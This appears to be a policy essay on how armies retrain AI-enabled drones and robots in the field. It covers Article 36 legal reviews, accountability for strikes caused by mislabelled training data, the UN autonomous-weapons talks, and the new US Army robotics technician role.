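Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty binds Britain and Australia as parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, and according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined a treaty. But American reviews began before the protocol, under a policy that Wood and Hamilton date to 1974, and the duty not to use unlawful weapons implies some responsibility to examine them first.

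Article 36 doesn't define "new", and its drafters weren't thinking of weapons that change after delivery. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines who must review weapons that use AI and what they must review. For soldier-led adaptation, the difficulty is deciding when retraining produces something the lawyers haven't already considered.

On a narrow reading of the law, an update seldom requires a new legal review. A drone that learns to recognise the same tanks under different netting still has the same warhead, type of target and purpose, and better recognition alone doesn't call for a review. Reviewing every update would also take lawyers away from more important changes and leave the drone using a model known to be worse in the meantime.

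The case for a broader reading is that a reviewer of an autonomous weapon has to judge its model as well as its warhead. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and an autonomous weapon's ability to do this depends largely on its model. If retraining doubles the rate at which the drone mistakes tractors for tanks, the facts behind the first review no longer hold, even though the hardware and official purpose are the same.

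The broader reading is more convincing for changes to target selection, but under it the natural trigger for a new review is test results, not retraining itself. Lawyers could approve a weapon together with its limits, such as a list of target types, a maximum rate of false identifications and a required set of tests. An update that stayed within those limits would need no new review, but one that added a target type or exceeded the error rate would. The tests would have to be good, because neither lawyers nor engineers can judge an update by inspecting the weights.

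American policy avoids part of the dispute because Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of intended "modifications" as well as new purchases. The directive doesn't specify whether a nightly update is a modification. If every update counted, a 10-day legal review like the one in the counter-drone memo would take more than three times as long as West and colleagues' longest deadline. Reviewing limits in advance would remove most of that delay.

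### Who answers for a lesson that goes wrong

Suppose a soldier labels a picture of a fuel lorry as a missile launcher. A specialist retrains a drone's model on that picture, an officer approves the new version after it passes its tests, and a month later another unit's drone running that version destroys a civilian fuel lorry. Several people helped to cause the attack, and each may have acted reasonably.

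The soldier made an honest mistake about a difficult picture. War crimes generally require more, such as intent or knowledge, so a bad label would rarely make a soldier a criminal. It would be different if the soldier had mislabelled the lorry on purpose. An army also has a practical reason not to punish honest errors, because soldiers who expect punishment will stop submitting corrections.

The commander who ordered the attack has a clearer duty. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for making sure that force is used lawfully, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable. But a commander can judge a weapon only on the information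 available. A commander who sends out a drone knowing that its new model was not tested is much more blameworthy than one who relied on a false test report.

A developer's responsibility depends mainly on contracts and national law. A company may reasonably refuse to guarantee a model that soldiers have changed, while the army may argue that the company sold a machine that was too easy to mislead. They could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand which changes the company will support. The state can't pass its responsibility to the company or the soldier, since international law holds the state responsible for the conduct of its armed forces.

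With so many contributors, an army could easily carry out an unlawful attack for which no individual bears much blame. Naming one person to approve each release would help, provided that person can see the test results and refuse. The approver shouldn't be the soldier who made the correction or the specialist who trained the model, because both have reasons to want the change released. A small unit at night may have nobody else awake who understands the results, which is a good reason to restrict what such a unit may change.

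### The UN talks and unpredictable weapons

On 21 November 2026, states meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not commit to making the rules binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. But the convention they were meeting under decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

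In these talks, weapons that change after approval matter mainly because they can be unpredictable. Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In November, it contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), many states called for a treaty at an earlier UN meeting in New York, and most of them wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

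How such a ban would affect soldier-led adaptation depends on what has to be predictable. Hardly any weapon with a neural network, retrained or not, would meet a standard that required predicting its exact response to every scene. If the standard covered only the weapon's effects within a defined area and time, against defined types of target, an updated weapon could meet it after enough testing. States have two years to choose their wording, and the November decision doesn't oblige them to cover retraining.

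### Whether weapons should learn in use

Most of the methods soldiers could use allow a pause between making a correction and relying on the result. A weapon that learns in use has no such pause, because its policy changes while it operates and each change takes effect immediately.

The practical case for banning learning after launch is strong where it affects the choice of targets. Nobody can run 299 trials between one attack and the next. A lawyer has no fixed version to review, and the commander who launched the weapon can't know which version will be attacking an hour later. An enemy could also influence what the weapon learns. Wood and Hamilton's warning about small changes in training data applies especially here, since the data would come from a battlefield and nobody would have checked them.

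A ban on weapons learning during use would still let armies retrain them between missions. A wider ban, on any learned change after approval, would have serious drawbacks, because a fixed model can fail in new surroundings. For example, if farmers in a country drive machinery that a drone's original model doesn't recognise, that model may endanger civilians more than a retrained one would. Updating the model would then serve the purpose of the law better than leaving it unchanged. Forbidding official updates might also encourage private arrangements like those between Ukrainian units and volunteers.

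Some learning in use may be acceptable if it can't affect the use of force. For example, a robot might adjust to slippery ground as it drives, while ordinary software keeps it below a fixed speed and away from people. The limits have to cover the harm the learning could do. An armed robot that learns a new route may end up somewhere its operator never meant it to fight, so its approved area should stay fixed as well.

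A sensible rule would therefore freeze target selection during a mission, allow retraining between missions provided the new version passes its tests before use, and let driving adapt within limits that the learning software can't change. This would answer the objection that learning weapons are unpredictable, as far as testing can, but not Hinds's other objection, that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is morally wrong no matter how good the technology is. A state that accepts this second objection would have to keep those decisions with people however well a weapon performed in tests, although its supply robots and mine-hunting drones could keep learning.

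## Who in the unit does the adapting

A rule that lets units retrain their machines between missions is useful only if somebody can do the work in time. Take a platoon whose scout drones have stopped reporting vehicles parked under a new kind of netting. Between the problem and the cure there are seven jobs:

1. A soldier notices that the drones are missing vehicles.
2. The crew saves the video and labels the vehicles in it.
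3. The operator changes a setting, such as the alarm threshold, as a stopgap.
4. A specialist retrains the recognition model on the labelled pictures.
5. A tester compares the new model with the old one.
6. An officer who has seen the test results authorises the new model.
7. A technician installs it on every drone that needs it.

A person has to be in the field with an agent to notice that it needs adapting. Retraining it requires a powerful computer and a long education, and authorising the change requires rank and some independence from whoever made it. Hardly anyone has all of these, so the work has to pass between people, and each handover takes time.

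West and colleagues want every unit with robots to have at least four kinds of people: operators who can recognise when a machine needs changing, technicians who can swap hardware, digital specialists who can install new models, and someone to deal with experts elsewhere. None of them has testing as a main job, which seems a mistake, because a busy specialist will be tempted to skip it.

### Three ways to divide the work

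An army could train every operator to adapt machines, place a few specialists in each unit, or have a central team serve many units.

Some US special forces soldiers can already repair drones in the field and make basic modifications. Myers (2026) reports in *10th Special Forces Group Enhances Drone Proficiency Through Advanced Training* that in February 2026, members of the group spent three weeks learning to solder, assemble, program and fly small drones. One instructor compared a dead motor to a jammed rifle, which a soldier clears before carrying on. The comparison suits motors, whose failure is easy to see, but not neural networks, because nobody can tell by looking at one which weight is making it miss vehicles.

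Central teams do most of the retraining today, as in the Navy's mine-hunting project. The Army's C5ISR Center works similarly, and according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, it is also helping companies build its recognition software into commercial drones. In February 2026, the Army activated an office to make autonomous systems work together under common control. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* describes the aim as formations of machines that soldiers don't have to integrate themselves.

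No published trial appears to have compared the three arrangements, so the table is a judgment.

| | Every operator adapts | Specialists in the unit | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours, for repairs and settings | Hours to days | Days or longer, depending on the queue |
| Skill needed | A little, in everyone | A lot, in a few people | The most, but all in one place |
| Consistency | Poor, because each crew makes its own changes | Good within a unit, uneven between units | Good everywhere |
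| Reliance on communications | Almost none | Short links within the unit | Heavy, in both directions |

Specialists in the unit look like the best compromise, but requests can easily overwhelm them. If 20 platoons each ask for one change a week and each change takes four hours, a brigade has 80 hours of work a week. One specialist couldn't do all of that and would have to start with faults that several platoons share.

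Dividing the jobs makes more sense than picking one arrangement for all of them. Operators should notice faults, record them and adjust settings within fixed limits. A specialist nearby should sort the recordings, then test and install changes. A central team can usually retrain large recognition models, provided the unit has an older model to fall back on when the link fails. The unit can handle small jobs itself, such as fitting a robot's planner settings to a few takeovers, because a laptop is enough.

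### The Army's robotics technicians

On 2 October 2026, ten warrant officers at Fort Bragg became the US Army's first robotics technicians (job code 390A). Warrant officers are technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. The technicians' work includes programming, building and repairing robots and fitting them into combat operations, according to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). Jerry Brown, the senior warrant officer of 1st Special Forces Command, said the Army had decided the work couldn't be an extra duty for members of special forces teams, who already have demanding jobs.

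The Army chose the Robotics Technician Integrators through interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). During the 19-week course, they wrote code and worked with ground robots, several types of drone, sensors, jamming equipment and mesh networks, in which each machine passes on data for the others.

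Other accounts of the training give its length as 18 or 20 weeks. DVIDS's *Robotics technology Integrators Course* (2026) lists nine modules, including network engineering, payloads and working in contested environments. Students build drones that can take off, navigate and complete tasks with little human input. Some must navigate without GPS or radio, according to Military Times. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026), an Army account of the first class, describes a final two-week exercise against a live opponent free to choose tactics.

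The Army teaches operators separately from robotics technicians. Wasickanin explains that operators learn to fly, deploy and maintain drones, while technicians learn enough about the underlying design to take a machine apart, modify it and rebuild it for a problem that standard equipment can't solve. Justin Ryan, who runs the technicians' course, said the force needed a soldier who could tailor robots quickly as needs changed. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports a similar view from the head of special forces training, who thinks battlefield autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics.

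As first described, the job was mostly planning and supply. In 2024, Maj. Gen. Jason Slider, then commander of the special warfare school, told Task & Purpose in *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* that the Army needed somebody to plan robot operations, manage expendable machines and their payloads, and get them to soldiers at the front. The 2026 course adds a good deal of engineering.

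The technicians may still have little time for engineering. They will serve at brigade and group level, where one of their main tasks is to advise commanders. Michael Updike, who designed the programme, told Lawrence that it began because people at brigade level and above lacked understanding of how to use robots in operations. An adviser at brigade headquarters could easily spend the week in planning meetings while a platoon's drones keep failing to detect vehicles. The course covers machine learning, but none of these accounts describes a technician retraining a model on a fielded machine.

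There are also very few of these technicians. Each 19-week course graduates ten, so back-to-back classes would produce about 27 a year, and at least one of the first ten has stayed on as an instructor. The number of people who can fly drones is growing much faster than the number who can change them, because the Army trains about 30 drone specialists every week for a separate enlisted job (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*).

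The Army intends to train more technicians. An October memo ordered personnel officials to add drone and robotics specialist positions to all applicable units, according to Military Times. The Army also has a new career field for officers in AI and machine learning. *Army stands up AI, machine-learning career field for officers* (Sampson, 2025) reports that these officers will receive graduate-level training and will help field robots. Based on their training, they seem better prepared than the technicians to retrain models, though the technicians should be better at getting the retrained models to work on a drone in the field.

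An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point supports having such specialists. It argues that as software takes over navigation and target recognition, soldiers will spend less time flying and more time supervising machines and checking their recommendations. On that view, a shortage of people who can do this well will limit an army more than a shortage of pilots.

### Brigades that test drones first

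Some ordinary brigades also help with adaptation. Under its Transformation in Contact programme, the Army gives selected brigades new drones, jammers and radios before it has written doctrine for using them. One brigade of the 10th Mountain Division took 144 experimental drones to an exercise in Germany in January 2025, according to *How Ukraine’s Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite Its Battle Doctrine* (2025).

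Military Times visited an armoured brigade at Fort Stewart that was taking part. Specialist Lathan Thomley, a cavalry scout, had volunteered to fly its drones. He had not been to a formal drone school, and practised on the commercial game Liftoff before flying real drones. Feedback from operators like him influences how the brigade uses drones, how many it gets, and how they fit in with tanks.

These soldiers have influence, but the report from Fort Stewart doesn't mention anyone there changing a drone's software. If Thomley finds that a drone is easier to hide when it flies along a tree line, he can fly it that way the same afternoon. But if the software keeps making the drone climb above the trees, he can only report the fault. The same applied at Fort Bragg in August 2026, where soldiers and companies tested drones and robotic mine-clearing equipment together. According to Military Times,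 they collected feedback for future Army equipment. That feedback will help whichever unit receives the next version.

Soldiers can make more changes to hardware. The Washington Times (2026) reports that soldiers have 3D-printed replacement drone parts in the field during exercises. This is repair, because a replacement part only returns the drone to its earlier condition. But soldiers can also use the same printer to adapt the drone without asking anyone, for example by making a bracket for a different camera.

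An army could measure how much adapting its soldiers do by counting the changes that reached a machine during an exercise and recording who made each one. The number of comments collected is a poor substitute, because a brigade can submit hundreds and finish the exercise with the same software.

### Ukrainian soldiers and engineers

In Ukraine, the people who fly drones work much closer to the people who alter them. Many Ukrainian brigades have their own workshops near the front, where technicians repair drones, change their radio equipment and fit munitions. Soldiers have gone directly to outside engineers for work that a workshop can't do, such as retraining recognition software after new Russian camouflage defeated it in 2022.

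Wiggins (2026) describes how Russian technicians and Ukrainian engineers have adapted drone hardware without waiting for a new model. Because jamming cuts radio links, many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable that connects them to the operator. The cable unwinds from a spool with a hollow core. Russian technicians fill the core with explosives, although the cable wound around them weakens the spray of fragments. Ukrainian engineers use it to house the drone's electronics.

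Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, two years ago, but it is hard to find any Ukrainian unit without drones, according to the Associated Press, so both specialists and ordinary units gain experience. The disadvantage of units dealing directly with engineers is inconsistent software, which West and colleagues warn about.

American troops had two chances in 2026 to measure themselves against this experience. In April and May, about 3,500 US soldiers faced an opposing force that included Ukrainian drone operators in Combined Resolve, an exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. The Ukrainians outperformed the Americans, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The article attributes the result to four and a half years of practice that training in the United States can't reproduce.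 That is plausible, but it makes the exercise weak evidence about who should adapt machines, because the Ukrainians might have won even with unaltered drones.

About a dozen Ukrainians advised the Americans at the Saber Junction exercise in August and September. The main American unit, the 173rd Airborne Brigade, had sent soldiers to Ukraine to learn earlier in the year. The Associated Press reports that the Army unit running the exercise had 1,900 drones. About half of the brigade's encounters with the opposing force began with drones. The Army's chief technology officer cited the brigade's performance as proof that the Army was right to spread drones across the whole brigade, and argued that a separate drone corps would keep what it learned to itself.

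The argument is reasonable, but the exercise doesn't prove it, because no comparable brigade fought with its drones grouped in one specialised unit. It also matters which skills an army spreads. Flying and noticing faults are worth teaching widely, but if retraining were too, every battalion would need its own machine learning engineer, and each battalion's drones would soon differ from the others'.

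### The Australian proposal

The Australian Army has no equivalent of the robotics technicians. West and colleagues considered two ways to give its robots the ability to change. The army could require each type of robot to be adaptable by itself, or create a support element that adapts all of them. They chose to develop the second option.

The element would contain AI technicians, robotics engineers, software integrators and digital support specialists. They would fit new payloads, install updated models and share new data between units. They would also have a link to laboratories, simulations and stores of tested models. Liaison officers would turn a unit's problem into a task for researchers and bring back the answer.

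West and colleagues propose a sister unit for robots and AI, modelled on the existing Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit. The existing unit routinely produces mission data files, which help aircraft recognise new threats, and distributes them to aircraft on operations.

The precedent shows that a military can assign permanent staff to update machines, so that it doesn't have to invent a procedure during a war. It is weaker evidence that this would work at the scale small robots require, because military aircraft return to bases with technicians and secure links, whereas small robots are scattered among platoons and may come from a dozen manufacturers. The proposal doesn't give the new unit's size or cost.

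West and colleagues' call for a dedicated support element is also in some tension with their insistence that technical skills belong inside tactical units and not in headquarters or specialist support organisations. They partly resolve this by embedding the element "at the appropriate level", but leave open the hard question of which level that is. Support staff based with a brigade can reach a platoon in an hour but may have little to do in quiet weeks, while staff based with the joint force will always be busy, and units will wait longer for their help.

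One of their smaller ideas, a store of methods already tested and approved, would help either way. A unit that carried a copy could replace a failing detector with another from the store, even if its radio links were jammed.

The case for the new unit rests on five gaps that West and colleagues find in Australian forces:

- No team has the job of changing robots in the field, so updates normally go through the manufacturer or the purchasing system.
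- The forces have no uniformed machine learning engineers, data engineers or people who manage AI models. Civilian industry has no established trade for looking after AI models on deployed robots either, so the army can't simply hire them. Government defence scientists support operations, but giving combat units real-time help is not part of their role.
- Robots record large amounts of data that tactical units mostly can't get at.
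- No standing process allows quick software changes in the field, because of certification.
- Doctrine contains ambitions for adaptable robots but no procedure or authority for adapting them.

On their own, the American technicians would help with only the first two. Any one of the other three could still leave a well-trained person with no lawful or practical way to change a machine.

West and colleagues accept that not every operation needs rapid changes and some coalitions or legal rules may forbid them. But they warn against saving adaptation for a major war, because the army would then be learning how to do it when mistakes do the most harm.

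### What stops a trained soldier from changing anything

Suppose one of the new technicians has 500 labelled pictures of vehicles under the new netting, a good laptop and a free evening. The drones' manufacturer could still prevent the technician from updating the recognition model. The drone may accept only files that carry the company's signature. The company may have supplied the model in a form that can run but can't learn. Or the contract may allow only the company to make changes, even if the technician is able to make them.

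The technician may not even have the 500 pictures. Drones often record in a format that only the manufacturer's software can read. West and colleagues also list secrecy rules, low-bandwidth radio links and systems that don't share data as obstacles. A video may reach headquarters with a classification that prevents the technician from copying it onto the training computer.

Some of these restrictions are reasonable. A signature check keeps out an enemy's files as well as a technician's, and a company responsible for a drone's safety has reason to object to outsiders editing its software. An army could keep the check and still allow changes by holding its own signing key. It has to negotiate this before buying the drones, because afterwards the company has little reason to agree.

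That is roughly what West and colleagues recommend. They want contracts to require documented interfaces, replaceable software components and tools for changing settings and installing patches in the field. The defence department would keep control of the development kits and update tools, so its own people or another company could make changes. It would also refuse to buy closed designs that prevent adaptation in the field.

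American policy is moving the same way. In three January 2026 memos on AI and innovation, the Pentagon pushed for wider access to data and for modular, open designs. In *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the memos to affect how contractors write their terms on data and intellectual property. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems will write and enforce open-architecture requirements for drones.

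An open architecture, though, only lets a technician replace the manufacturer's recognition model with another that fits the same interface. It does not provide the original model's weights or training images, so the technician may be unable to retrain it. The army would need its own replacement model.

Commanders can get around a closed drone by buying a different one. Since July 2025, US Army colonels and Navy captains have been able to buy and test small drones on their own authority, including 3D-printed prototypes, as long as the drones meet security criteria, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. A brigade that builds its own drone from parts it understands can change nearly all of it. But permission to buy a drone doesn't include permission to alter its software, and technicians have to learn each new type.

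Training people therefore helps much less without these other changes. The robotics technicians started in Army special operations, whose commander has already complained to senators about vendors' control.

### New leaders and a new command

The Army lost two strong supporters of rapid drone experiments in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed its chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, in April, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll left in early September. George's successor, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, ordered an experimental drone battalion within the 173rd Airborne Brigade to return to ordinary infantry work after nearly a year, according to the Associated Press. The Army says it had always planned the battalion's return.

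Closing the battalion removes a place where soldiers could try out changes full time. LaNeve has also said that the Army is extending the robotics technicians' job across the force, so the closure doesn't mean that the new leadership opposes specialists. If drones are to be everywhere and no unit is to specialise in them, ordinary brigades will need those technicians more.

The larger change may come from the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth wants this headquarters, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's separate drone efforts. Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, set deadlines in a memo on 30 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team was to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and is to have the command working by 1 October 2027.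 The career fields matter most here because they determine how many people in each unit could change a machine.

The project's leaders say they want adaptation at the front. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes an October letter to industry in which they promised to remove barriers to service members' initiative and named sergeants as one of the country's two main strengths. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders plan to connect robotics companies directly with units and let each regional commander choose a different mix of machines. Direct contact should get a soldier's complaint to an engineer sooner, though the engineer would still make the change. Different mixes would suit local conditions, but a technician who moved from Europe to the Pacific might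 have to start again with unfamiliar drones.

Some of the command's powers depend on Congress. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own career fields and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. With authority over testing, the command could shorten the wait for approval by clearing small changes quickly. But the House has no matching provision, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the new command as uncertain. According to the November memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers without new legislation. None of the published plans settles whether a brigade's technician may install a retrained model without the manufacturer's consent.
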